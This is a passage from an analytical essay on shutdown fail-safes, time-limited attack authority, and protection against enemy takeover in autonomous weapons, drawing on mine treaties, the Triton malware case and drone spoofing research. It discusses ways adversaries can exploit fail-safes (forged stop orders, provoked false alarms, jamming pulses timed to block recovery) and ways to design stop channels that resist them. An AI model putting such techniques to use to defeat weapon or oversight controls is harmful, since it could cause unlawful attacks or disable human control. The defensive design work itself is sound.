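| Return or land | A weapon loose over the battlefield | Live explosives on the ground, perhaps in the wrong place | Yes, if the owner can reach it |
| Disarm the fuze | Detonation by the fuze | The force of a crash, and explosive that a fire could set off | Depends on the fuze |
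| Self-neutralise | Use as a weapon in its present condition | Explosive, and any secrets in the memory | Usually only by repair |
| Erase keys and software | Theft of secrets and use of stolen keys | All the physical danger | Only by reloading them |
| Self-destruct | Capture and later use of the weapon | Blast and fragments, or a damaged live munition if it fails | No |

An abort works only up to a certain point in the attack. The aircraft in the earlier runtime-assurance example needed 62.5 metres of height to pull out of its fastest dive. A munition with the same limits would pass that height a little over a second before impact. After that, an abort order could not save the target by making the munition climb, though it might still steer the munition to one side or lock the fuze. Aborting also doesn't fix the cause of a mistake, so a classifier that has labelled one bus as a tank may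 do the same with the next.

Holding fire is the most useful response to an uncertain alarm, because the crew can investigate without losing the weapon. But if software can block and unblock the warhead, so can an intruder who controls that software. A separate circuit that interrupts the firing signal is safer, particularly if only a technician on the ground can reset it.

Returning home depends on navigation, which the enemy may have corrupted. By the Iranian engineer's account of the captured RQ-170, false coordinates led the drone to land in Iran when it was trying to return to base. A munition that detects signs of false position data should therefore not use that data to get home. It could instead use its motion sensors to fly back towards the area it came from, although the error grows along the way. Many one-way munitions cannot land safely, so they would crash even if they returned.

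Disarming the fuze is often the most valuable step because the warhead does most of the damage, but the body of the weapon can still kill. A 15-kilogram munition flying at 50 metres a second has about 19,000 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 15 × 50²), roughly as much as a small car moving at 20 kilometres an hour. Some fuzes also unlock through a mechanical movement that the weapon cannot reverse. A weapon with such a fuze may do the least harm by flying over empty ground and detonating there.

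*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on landmines, distinguishes three ways to disable a munition automatically. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. An enemy with a workshop can still fit a new battery, so "irreversible" describes the component rather than the weapon. A deminer can rarely tell from the outside whether a munition is live, and so has to treat every munition as live.

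Erasing keys and software protects the rest of the fleet but does not make the weapon safer for anyone standing beside it. It should normally be the last step of a shutdown, because a munition that erases its flight software in the air can no longer steer away from people. It also destroys evidence that investigators would need to work out whether an attack or a fault caused the shutdown.

Self-destruction may be the most complete way to make a munition safe over open sea, but over a town the explosion could harm people below. A failed attempt can be worse than none, because it may leave a damaged munition with a fuze in an unknown condition. Designers might also want a weapon to explode when someone opens it, which protects its secrets but can kill a deminer. The mines protocol bans a similar design, a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still go off after the mine has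 stopped working.

### A safe state for each type of weapon

Most weapons need a sequence of these steps, and the sequence depends on what keeps the weapon from hurting people. A drone has to stay in the air until it finds clear ground, while a ground vehicle can simply brake.

| Weapon | What can happen if it just switches off | Better first response | Where it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small armed quadcopter | It falls on the people below | Hold fire and move away from them | On clear ground with the fuze locked |
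| Fixed-wing loitering munition | It crashes with a live warhead | Lock the fuze and keep flying | On empty ground, neutralised or destroyed |
| Armed drone boat | It drifts into another vessel's path | Hold fire, show lights and leave the shipping lane slowly | At anchor or under tow, with the throttle disconnected |
| Ship's defensive gun | An incoming missile gets through | Require a person to approve each engagement | Off, once another defence has taken over |
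| Armed ground vehicle or sentry gun | The enemy may capture it | Hold fire and brake | Powered down, with the ammunition feed disconnected |
| Scattered landmine | It may explode later if only part of it has failed | Self-destruct, since it cannot move | Destroyed, or inert with a dead battery |

The ground vehicle comes closest to being safe when switched off, although it may block a road that ambulances need. The gun is the hardest case because its safe state depends on what the enemy is doing. Switching it off during an attack may result in the ship being sunk, though it does little harm when nothing is in the sky.

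The safe response also depends on which part is compromised. If an intruder controls the boat's steering, trying to leave the lane slowly could cause a collision, and stopping the engine might then be the better choice. A designer needs at least one fallback that does not use the suspect component, which is easiest with a simple mechanical fallback.

### Mines that had to become harmless

For more than a century, governments have required some weapons to shut themselves down. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

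An hour is still long enough for accidents, because a mine drifting in a two-knot current can travel 3.7 kilometres in that time. The convention also has large gaps. Countries without mines of the required kind promised only to convert theirs "as soon as possible", and the rules apply only if every country fighting in the war has joined the convention. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the rules have never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it concludes that they influenced customary law. The convention is therefore good evidence that states accepted the principle, but it does not show how often the mechanisms worked.

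The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) added numerical limits, set out in its Technical Annex, for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, and with both mechanisms together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

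Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 are allowed to remain after a month, and up to 10 to still work after four months. If self-destruction fails at the full permitted rate, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000. Deminers still have to find and clear all 1,000, including the ones the back-up disabled.

The limits are looser for other mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need an effective mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either feature if they fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. In effect, the protocol accepts either human supervision or automatic shutdown. States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Belarus made a declaration under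 this provision in 2004.

When mines fail to shut down, the army that laid them may have left long ago. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), makes the government that controls the territory responsible for clearing the mines.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, or submunitions, some of which fail to explode. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and reprinted in GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), a handbook from a demining centre in Geneva, bans these weapons for the countries that have joined it. It exempts a weapon with explosive submunitions from the definition if the weapon meets five conditions:

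- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each one weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each one is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each one has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each one has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The condition about detecting a single target covers weapons such as the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground for vehicles with their own sensors and fire at what they find. These submunitions are arguably autonomous weapons by the definition used here, and states have already made automatic shutdown a condition of exempting such weapons from a ban.

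The convention sets no permitted failure rate. During the negotiations some governments wanted to exempt submunitions that rarely failed, but the final text sets conditions on the number, weight and design of the submunitions instead. This avoids arguments over test results, although a weapon can then meet all five conditions with a self-destruction mechanism that works poorly.

### Required and observed reliability

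Failure rates in combat have been much higher than advertised. The best-known case is the M85, an Israeli submunition with a back-up self-destruct mechanism, which failed about 1% of the time in tests. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), the demining charity Norwegian People's Aid examined strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon and put the failure rate at around 10%. The exact figure is uncertain because investigators arriving after a war must estimate how many submunitions fell, but a tenfold gap is too large to be a counting error.

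The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that US forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol. About 12 should have failed at the claimed reliability of 99.99%, but a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait found nearly 2,000 that had failed, at least 1.7% of the total.

It is less clear whether those mines would have broken the later rules. The 1.7% rate is well within the 10% failure rate allowed for self-destruction alone. It would be 17 times the combined limit if all the mines could still explode on contact, but some had probably stopped working, and others may never have activated and so would not count. The finding casts more doubt on the claimed reliability than on whether the protocol's standard can be met.

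| Weapon | Required or claimed failure rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mines under the 1996 protocol | At most 10% not self-destructed after 30 days; at most 0.1% still working after 120 days | No comparable combat count |
| US self-destructing mines, Kuwait, 1991 | About 0.01% | At least 1.7% left unexploded |
| M85 submunitions, Lebanon, 2006 | About 1% in tests | About 10% |

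Tests usually use well-kept munitions on firm, level ground. In war, crews fire older stock into mud and trees, and a submunition's main fuze may not go off if it lands softly or at an angle. A back-up fuze can fail for the same reason as the main one, for example if rough handling damages both.

Low failure rates are also expensive to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mechanism in 1,000 fails, an army has to run about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. That is feasible for a cheap mine, but with a $50,000 munition that destroys itself in every trial, the tests would cost $150 million, and a major design change could mean repeating them. Engineers can test the parts separately for much less, but they may miss failures that arise when the parts work together.

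All these mechanisms failed without anybody trying to defeat them. An enemy who gains access to an autonomous weapon's software could cancel a self-destruct timer or set it off early, and a test for accidental failures would not reveal either possibility. A draining battery is harder to attack because an intruder can't recharge it by radio, though they may be able to make it last longer by switching off equipment.

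## Triggering a shutdown and returning from it

An autonomous weapon can have several shutdown triggers, whereas a self-destructing mine needs only a timer. An enemy may try to block some of these triggers and set off others. After a shutdown, a person or an automated system also has to determine whether the weapon may attack again.

### Five triggers

| Trigger | Does it work without a link? | What can set it off needlessly | What can keep it from working |
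|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's stop command | No | A mistaken operator or a forged order | Jamming |
| Loss of link | Yes | A hill, a broken antenna or jamming | An enemy who can pass for the crew |
| Time or area limit | Yes | A false time or position | A false time or position |
| Tamper sensor | Yes | Turbulence or a faulty sensor | A skilled laboratory |
| Onboard alarm | Yes | Wind, or signals sent to provoke it | An intruder who stays below its threshold |

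A stop command is the only one of these triggers that can be based on information the weapon lacks, such as news that a ceasefire has begun. The others work without a radio, but they respond only to conditions the designers foresaw.

Loss of link is weak evidence of an attack because it happens often. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), drones that operate without a constant live human link have become fairly common in Ukraine. A weapon that landed every time it lost its link would complete few missions there. A weapon could instead ignore short gaps and hold fire after longer ones.

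Time and area limits are the simplest triggers to program, but they need a clock and a position reading that the enemy cannot falsify. A weapon that sets its clock by satellite could operate past its time limit if it accepts false signals, so a separate onboard clock should time the limit.

The right response to a tamper-sensor alert depends on where the weapon is. On the ground, someone may have opened the casing, so erasing the keys makes sense. In flight, nobody can open the casing, so vibration is the more likely cause and holding fire is enough.

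### Stop commands and expiring permission

Jamming can block a stop command and let an attack go ahead. Under time-limited authority, permission to attack expires unless an authorised source renews it, so if jamming blocks the renewal, the permission runs out.

The weapon can still do harm before the permission expires. If it flies at 20 metres a second and each renewal lasts 30 seconds, it can travel 600 metres after the last valid renewal. It could attack anywhere in a circle of about 1.1 square kilometres, and its warhead could reach beyond the edge. If the same weapon relied on a stop command and the enemy jammed that command throughout a half-hour flight, it could travel 36 kilometres.

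A shorter authority reduces this exposure but expires needlessly more often. Suppose the station sends a renewal every five seconds and one in ten is lost at random. A 30-second authority expires only if six renewals in a row are lost, which would happen on about one half-hour flight in 3,000. Cutting the authority to 15 seconds halves the exposure from 600 metres to 300, but the authority would then expire after three losses in a row, about once every three flights. If half the renewals are lost, even a 30-second authority would expire about three times a flight.

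The weapon should count the 30 seconds from when the station sent the renewal. If it counts from arrival, an enemy can hold back a renewal and deliver it late. Under MAVLink's rule, which accepts messages up to a minute old, the delay could extend the exposure to 90 seconds, or 1,800 metres.

An expiring permission doesn't help if the enemy has stolen the key or controls the operator's station, because the enemy can keep renewing it. Nor does it help if the program that checks the time is compromised. A separate timer that interrupts the firing circuit would solve the second problem, much as a separate timer chip forced restarts in the experiments by Abdi and colleagues. The timer should not affect the flight controls, so that the munition can still reach clear ground.

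The main drawback is that a 30-second authority usually prevents a jammed weapon from finishing its attack, and armies want autonomy partly so that it can. A ten-minute authority would allow more attacks, but a weapon moving at 20 metres a second could travel 12 kilometres in that time. An authority that lasts the whole flight is just the time limit the crew set before launch.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed a related rule in June 2026 in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a fixed period for authorisation and abort if none arrived. A munition could reposition or collect sensor data on its own, but would need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian infrastructure. Oktenli would put the check outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware the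 AI does not control, so that an enemy who misleads the AI cannot also bypass the check.

Asking for permission near the end of the flight means the approval can reflect what the weapon has found. But it also requires a working link when the crew's signal is weakest.

### Whether to stop when an alarm sounds

An onboard alarm calls for a judgement about costs, since many alarms are false. Suppose that 1 mission in 1,000 is compromised, and that the alarm catches 99% of compromises but also sounds on 1% of clean missions. Over 100,000 missions, the results would look like this:

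| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are genuine, so the chance of compromise after an alarm is about 9%. That is still 90 times the chance before the alarm.

Let *p* be the chance of compromise after an alarm, *C* the extra harm from continuing while compromised, and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping pays on average if

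*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Here this means 99 × *C* > 999 × *S*, so *C* must be more than about ten times *S*. A munition that might hit a bus passes this test easily if a needless stop wastes only the munition. A ship's defensive gun passes when the sky is empty, but may fail when a missile is approaching, because a needless stop could then lead to the loss of the ship.

Whether a munition should shut down after an alarm also depends on the form of shutdown. Suppose continuing while compromised causes a loss of 100 units, holding fire for a minute a loss of 1, and self-destruction a loss of 50. If the expected loss from continuing after an alarm is about 9 units, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.9 units for holding fire and 45 for self-destruction, so the munition should hold fire but not self-destruct. This assumes that holding fire removes the danger, which requires a firing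 circuit the intruder cannot reach.

The minute also allows time for another check. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates raises an alarm, the chance of compromise goes up from 9% to about 91%, and a more drastic step may be worthwhile.

### When the enemy can set off the alarm

The 9% figure depends on a false-alarm rate that engineers measured when nobody was trying to change it. An enemy may be able to trigger an alarm without compromising the weapon, for example by sending a crude false signal that the weapon correctly rejects. If the enemy does this on 20% of the clean missions, the number of false alarms rises from 999 to about 20,800. The chance that an alarm indicates a real compromise then falls from 9% to 0.5%, and stopping is the better choice only if continuing while compromised is about 210 times as bad as a needless stop. Crews who see so many false alarms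 may also start to dismiss real ones, which would help an intruder.

The enemy can change the base rate of 1 in 1,000 as well. Someone who finds a flaw in shared software has no reason to use it evenly across 1,000 missions, and may save it for one important battle. If the chance of compromise that day is 1 in 10, the same alarm means a 92% chance of compromise. A peacetime average is therefore of little help to the crew in judging an alarm on the day of a major attack.

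The enemy's choices also depend on how the weapon responds to alarms. If it lands at every alarm, the enemy can bring it down by provoking alarms, but if the crew ignores them, breaking in becomes more attractive. No alarm threshold solves both problems, but a designer can make a needless stop quick to recover from, so that an enemy who provokes one gains only a short delay.

### Shutdown as the enemy's aim

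An attacker may want a safety system to act when it shouldn't, or to fail when it should act. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, identifies these as the two main effects of attacking the safety controller in an industrial plant. For soldiers under attack from a drone, making its safety system act when it shouldn't will often be enough. The Ukrainian unit that told Russian drones to reconnect to their controllers needed only one command with a predictable result.

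Fail-safes are designed to behave predictably. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes how four popular consumer drones from three manufacturers react when satellite navigation fails. All four stopped following their route and hovered. Once a signal returned, two went back to using satellite navigation but stayed where they were, one resumed its route automatically, and the fourth did not go back to satellite navigation by itself.

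The team showed in field tests and simulations that false signals could move all four drones in a chosen direction. One reason was that the manufacturers had designed the drones to recover from ordinary gaps in reception, without considering an enemy. A receiver that has just lost its signal may mistake a false signal for the real one returning.

Noh and colleagues found that one drone model reacted only after repeated errors. This avoided needless stops in cities, where tall buildings disturb satellite signals, but gave false signals more opportunity to mislead the drone. The drones in the study were unarmed and had civilian receivers, so the results apply best to weapons built from similar parts.

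Forcing a shutdown can also backfire. A jammed drone may hover or land at the place the defender wanted to protect, with any explosives still on board.

### Stopping a whole fleet

If investigators find that an enemy can exploit a flaw in shared software, the army may need to stop every weapon that runs it. But an enemy would gain a great deal by forging the shutdown order, because a single message could disarm the army just before an attack.

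An automatic fleet stop needs a much higher threshold than a stop for one weapon. With 100 munitions, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on 63% of missions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Requiring alarms from five munitions reduces needless fleet stops to about 0.3% of missions. A compromise of all 100 would normally set off about 99 alarms, so it should still trigger a fleet stop.

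The 0.3% figure depends on false alarms being independent, but one jammer or a sudden change in the wind could set off dozens at once. Identical detectors also share blind spots, so an intruder who can avoid one alarm may avoid all 100.

A stop command may also reach only part of the fleet. If 60 munitions receive it and 40 do not, the crew needs to know which 40 are still attacking, but jamming may block their status reports as well. Time-limited authority avoids this problem because it needs no stop command that an enemy could block or forge. The commander stops sending renewals, and every munition that relies on them loses permission to attack within 30 seconds. But an enemy who destroys the station that sends the renewals also stops the whole fleet. Giving each group of weapons its own station limits that loss but leaves more stations to protect.

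Whichever method an army uses, a fleet-wide order to hold fire is much safer than a fleet-wide order to self-destruct, because a false hold order might lose the army some minutes of fighting, while a false self-destruct order would destroy every weapon that received it. The hold order should also put each type of weapon into its own safe state instead of switching them all off.

### The Triton attack

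The best-known case of a safety shutdown exposing intruders comes from a Saudi petrochemical refinery, where someone installed malicious software called Triton in the safety system in 2017. A safety system uses controllers separate from those that run the plant to shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. The FBI says Triton was designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely.

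The first shutdown, in June, was misdiagnosed as a mechanical glitch, according to Strategic Finance. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline, according to an E&E News investigation excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

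The safety controllers had several processors that compared their code with one another. According to a report by the security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017), the controllers shut the process down when the code failed this comparison. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports that the FBI blamed bugs in the malicious software. The controllers needed only to detect the mismatch and have a safe response ready, without having to identify an intruder.

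People took longer to work out the cause. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, say that the specialists who supported the safety system did not at first see a cybersecurity problem. The owner called in security experts only after repeated failures. The experts found intruders who had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

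The attackers probably did not want a shutdown. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that he and others meant to disable the safety system while it appeared to work normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. By that account, a fault in their own software caused both shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations.

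The Triton case supports treating an unexplained shutdown as possible evidence of an attack. It is weaker evidence that safety systems can catch intruders, because a more careful programmer might not have caused the fault. Entering the safe state also shut the refinery down for several days, according to a US government advisory reproduced by Vulners, a database of software flaws.

A munition cannot wait in the air for days while experts examine it, and if it self-destructs, it destroys much of the kind of evidence that made the refinery's second shutdown so useful. An army can still learn from the refinery's first shutdown, in June. The refinery restarted without anyone finding the real cause, which gave the intruders another chance. A weapon that stops for no known reason should therefore stay out of use until someone has examined its software, even if it seems to work after a restart.

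### Flapping and hysteresis

Jamming and poor reception come and go, so a weapon that kept every restriction until a technician had examined it would often be useless for the rest of its flight. The simplest alternative is to restore permission as soon as the readings look normal, but this leads to flapping, in which the weapon repeatedly loses and regains permission because the readings hover around a threshold.

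Engineers prevent flapping, or rapid switching back and forth, with hysteresis, which makes the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching over. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20°C. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the idea to groups of software agents, which reverse a decision only if the change would improve the result by at least a set amount.

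Consider a munition that compares two estimates of its position. Under a simple rule, it may attack whenever they differ by no more than 20 metres. Under a rule with hysteresis, it also loses permission above 20 metres, but regains it only after three checks in a row below 10 metres:

| Check | Difference (m) | May it attack under the simple rule? | May it attack with hysteresis? |
|---|---|---|---|
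| 1 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 23 | No | No |
| 3 | 18 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 22 | No | No |
| 5 | 17 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 8 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes |

Under the simple rule, the munition could have attacked at the third check, between two readings that showed something was wrong.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* says designers must calibrate hysteresis on both sides, because too little lets the system keep flapping between states and too much keeps it in a state it should have left. In many machines, a minimum time between switches works equally well in both directions. But a weapon should wait only before regaining permission to attack, because a delay in losing it could let an attack go ahead on bad data.

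### Oktenli's rule for restoring permission

Oktenli turned this asymmetry into a general proposal in August 2026, in another article for the Modern War Institute. When a mandatory condition fails, the weapon should immediately lose the permission that depends on it. It should regain that permission only after sustained evidence, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. He writes that one clean camera frame should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted evidence.

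The proposal starts with a list of conditions for each kind of action. Navigating might require only a working motion sensor, whereas attacking might require a confirmed position, an identified target and a location outside any protected site. Lawyers and commanders could review this list before anyone used the weapon. The weapon would then apply separate rules for losing and regaining permission for each kind of action.

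A restored permission would also lapse when the evidence that justified it no longer applied, for example if the munition switched from the vehicle it was permitted to attack to another, or if its position estimate changed. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule. They would record what the weapon was allowed to do throughout an episode of jamming, and check whether short pulses of interference could make it regain permission too early.

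Oktenli does not set one waiting time for every weapon. He expects a defensive system facing many incoming missiles to need a different rule from a munition flying near civilians, which makes sense because a needless stop would have different consequences in each case.

Lasting evidence protects against checks that look clean by accident. If each check during an attack has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of ten clean checks in a row is about one in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). But a steady false signal can look clean for as long as the enemy transmits it, so waiting longer does not help. Only independent evidence, from a source the enemy has not corrupted, can expose it. Oktenli's list would let a designer rely on lasting evidence alone, which seems too weak for permission to attack.

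*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a drone control system with four levels of authority, which Oktenli ran 250 times in a browser-based simulation. The five scenarios included false satellite signals, lost radio contact and conflicting sensor readings. The simulated system detected a collapse in the reliability of its sensors in under 200 milliseconds and changed its level of authority in about 150 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover about 7 metres in that combined time. These times come from a simulated clock, not real hardware, and chosen scenarios cannot show how well the rules would work against an enemy who adapts to them.

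### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

If jamming makes a weapon lose permission to attack, an enemy can protect itself by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection to his own proposal and gives two replies.

He first points out that the enemy will attack sensors, navigation and communications anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full permission does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good argument against ignoring bad evidence. It shows that removing the sanctuary in this way would endanger other people, but not that there would be no sanctuary.

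He also replies that designers should decide in advance what a weapon can still do when jammed. It might keep navigating, tracking a target or relaying data while it waits. It might still be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need outside confirmation to attack others.

Tracking does little to remove the sanctuary. A munition that can only watch a tank poses little threat to it unless it can pass the tank's position to someone else, and jamming may prevent that too. Letting the munition attack when its own sensors agree does reduce the sanctuary, but the risk then lies in target recognition, which nobody can fully verify. Agreement between a colour camera and a thermal camera is reasonable grounds for attacking a tank in open country, but much weaker in a town, where buses and ambulances also have hot engines.

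Slow recovery also creates a problem that Oktenli's replies do not cover. He notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, and uses this to argue against restoring permission too quickly. But if a munition needs 30 seconds of clean evidence before it regains permission, a jammer can keep it from attacking with a one-second pulse every 30 seconds, transmitting only about 3% of the time. A longer wait protects better against a premature attack, but it also lets the jammer maintain the sanctuary with less frequent pulses.

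If terrain matching confirms the munition's position throughout the pulses, a short interruption in satellite reception need not restart the 30 seconds. This follows from Oktenli's principle that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. The solution works for position, which the munition can check in several ways, but not for anything that only the crew can confirm by radio.

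His replies are therefore enough for some weapons but not for others. Near civilians, a sanctuary is acceptable because the alternative is a weapon that attacks on evidence the enemy may have corrupted. In open country or at sea, where a wrong target is less likely, a military could reasonably accept weaker evidence. A ship cannot allow incoming missiles a sanctuary from its defensive gun, so its crew needs a second sensor or another gun that the same jamming does not affect.

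## Resisting takeover while staying under human control

An order that stops a weapon is useful to its owner and to the owner's enemy, so every means of control is also something to attack. A short argument captures the conflict:

1. To stop, recall or redirect a weapon after launch, its owner needs a channel whose orders the weapon obeys.
2. Anyone who obtains the channel's credentials, or finds a flaw in its implementation, can use it too.
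3. Closing the channel removes that risk, but it removes the owner's control as well.
4. An army can therefore make a weapon more secure only by making it less controllable.

The conclusion is too strong, although there is some truth in all three premises.

### Does control need a channel?

The channel can be a direct physical connection instead of a radio. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the crew of a ship's defensive gun sits beside it. The controls are wired in, and the crew can physically disable the gun if the software stops responding. An enemy would have to board the ship to do the same. People who supervise a weapon from a distance have to go through software, which gives an intruder another way in.

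Limits that the crew sets before launch need no communication channel, but they cannot be adjusted for a ceasefire that begins an hour later. With time-limited authority, the weapon stops without a stop order if its authority is not renewed, but the renewals still require a channel. Any weapon that is out of reach and has to respond to new information therefore needs a channel.

### Can someone always abuse the channel?

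Authentication, backed by formally verified software, greatly reduces the number of possible attackers. An attacker needs the key rather than just a radio, but could still get it, for instance by bribing an operator.

### Does closing the channel remove the risk?

Scharre calls cutting a weapon's communications link to keep hackers out "a strange choice". Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, so cutting the link removes only some of the risk. It also removes all of the owner's control after launch, leaving no way to retake a weapon that has been compromised.

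Whether the link is worth keeping depends on how often the owner can use it to recover a compromised weapon. Suppose a weapon without a link has a 1% chance of compromise, and adding a link doubles that to 2%. A compromised weapon does 100 units of harm if nobody stops it and 10 if the crew stops it quickly. Without the link, the expected harm is 1 unit (0.01 × 100). With the link, if the crew recovers a fraction *r* of compromised weapons, it is

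0.02 × (10*r* + 100(1 − *r*))

This is less than 1 if *r* is above about 56%. If the crew can stop three in four compromised weapons, the link reduces expected harm to 0.65 units. If an intruder who gets in through the link usually locks the crew out, so the crew stops only one in four, the link increases expected harm to 1.55 units.

Scharre acknowledges this problem when he warns of a single failure that both causes wrong attacks and prevents operators from retaking control. His case for keeping the link is therefore convincing only if the stop order can still work after an intruder takes over the rest of the weapon. The calculation also leaves out the link's value in letting the crew correct mistakes that involve no enemy.

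### A channel that can only stop

If one channel carries every kind of order, an attacker who steals its key can redirect the weapon as well as stop it. A designer can instead add a separate receiver whose only output is a wire that interrupts the firing circuit. This receiver cannot restore the circuit, steer the weapon or choose a target. Space rockets have long carried a similar receiver, independent of the guidance system, that lets a safety officer destroy a rocket that veers off course.

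The check can be simple. Before launch, the owner chooses a long random number for each weapon and loads only the number's hash into the receiver. Anyone who transmits the number stops that weapon. Because a hash is practically impossible to reverse, an enemy who takes the weapon apart cannot learn the number. An enemy who overhears the number can use it only against a weapon its owner already wanted to stop.

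A stop order is also short, so it can be sent slowly, which makes it harder to jam. In an earlier example, a jammer's signal reached a drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's. Suppose the ordinary link carries a million bits a second, and a stop channel spreads its signal across the same frequencies but sends only 100 bits a second. The stop channel then puts 10,000 times as much energy into each bit, which more than makes up for the jammer's advantage. A 256-bit number would take about 2.6 seconds to arrive. A closer or more powerful jammer could still block it.

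A thief who has the stop codes can disarm the weapons and slightly influence what a group of them hits. If ten munitions are searching for tanks, the thief can stop those nearest the tanks and let the others continue over a town, but cannot send any of them somewhere new.

The owner loses some control too, because a crew that can only stop a munition cannot steer it away from a crowd. One compromise is to load three or four safe landing areas before launch and let the crew choose among them over the channel. A thief could then send the munition only to an area the owner had already judged acceptable.

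### Requiring two people

A rule that two people must agree protects against one traitor, but it also makes an order slower and more likely to fail. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of being a traitor or having an intruder at the station, and a 90% chance of being able to respond in the few seconds that an urgent stop allows. If the operators are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

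| Who must send the order | Chance that traitors or intruders can send it | Chance that a genuine order goes out in time |
|---|---|---|
| A single operator | 1% | 90% |
| Both of two operators | 0.01% | 81% |
| Either of two operators | 2% | 99% |
| Any two of three operators | 0.03% | 97% |

An order to attack, search a new area or resume after a stop should need two operators, because it adds danger and can usually wait. Either operator alone should be able to order a stop. Compared with having a single operator, this raises the risk of a false stop from 1% to 2%, but it also raises the chance that a genuine stop goes out in time from 90% to 99%.

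These figures hold only if the operators are independent. An intruder who controls the software on both stations can act as both operators, and a commander whom both operators are afraid to refuse can direct them both.

### A valid stop order from a captured operator

A munition should carry out any valid stop order, even if the enemy might have forced the operator to send it. If enemy soldiers overrun a command post and force the operator to stop a munition, the order has the correct key and looks like any other. A munition that rejected it would sometimes reject genuine stop orders too. Carrying out the forced order loses the army one attack, whereas a munition that can reject valid stop orders could be impossible to stop when it has made a mistake.

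An army can limit the damage from an operator's capture by giving each operator authority over only a few weapons. It can also issue a duress code, which stops the weapon just as the normal code does but secretly warns other stations that someone is forcing the operator to act. Those stations can then cancel the captured key. A duress code is less useful if the captors know such codes exist and can threaten the operator into revealing which code is which.

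The munition should treat attack orders differently. Scharre notes that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side might dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick, but an autonomous weapon cannot use such common sense. Designers can supply a small part of that judgement, for example by having the weapon reject any search area that includes its owner's known positions and by requiring a second operator for every new target.

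A ship's gun is an exception to the rule that a weapon should always obey a stop command, because a false command during a missile attack could let a missile sink the ship. The crew can keep the stop switch on board, so that someone held captive elsewhere cannot be forced to use it.

### Contradictory orders from two valid stations

Suppose one station orders a munition to hold fire and another orders it to continue. If the munition follows the latest order, an enemy who controls one station only has to keep transmitting. If it follows the senior station, the enemy has a good reason to capture that station.

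A better rule is for the munition to follow the most restrictive order. If 0 stands for "hold fire" and 1 for "may attack", this is the minimum of the orders from all the stations. The minimum doesn't depend on the sequence in which the orders arrive, so an enemy gains nothing by delaying one of them. Similarly, when one launch centre in a US Minuteman nuclear missile squadron sends a launch order by itself, another centre can cancel it.

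The rule's drawback is that a captured station can keep the munition on hold for the rest of its flight. With three stations, any two could vote to cancel the third's key. Canceling a key would make the weapon more dangerous again, so it should require at least as much agreement as an order to attack.

Sometimes two orders conflict and neither is safer, as when one station sends the munition north and the other sends it south. Until the stations agree, the munition can hold fire and circle over a waiting area the crew chose before launch.

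### A recall the weapon cannot verify

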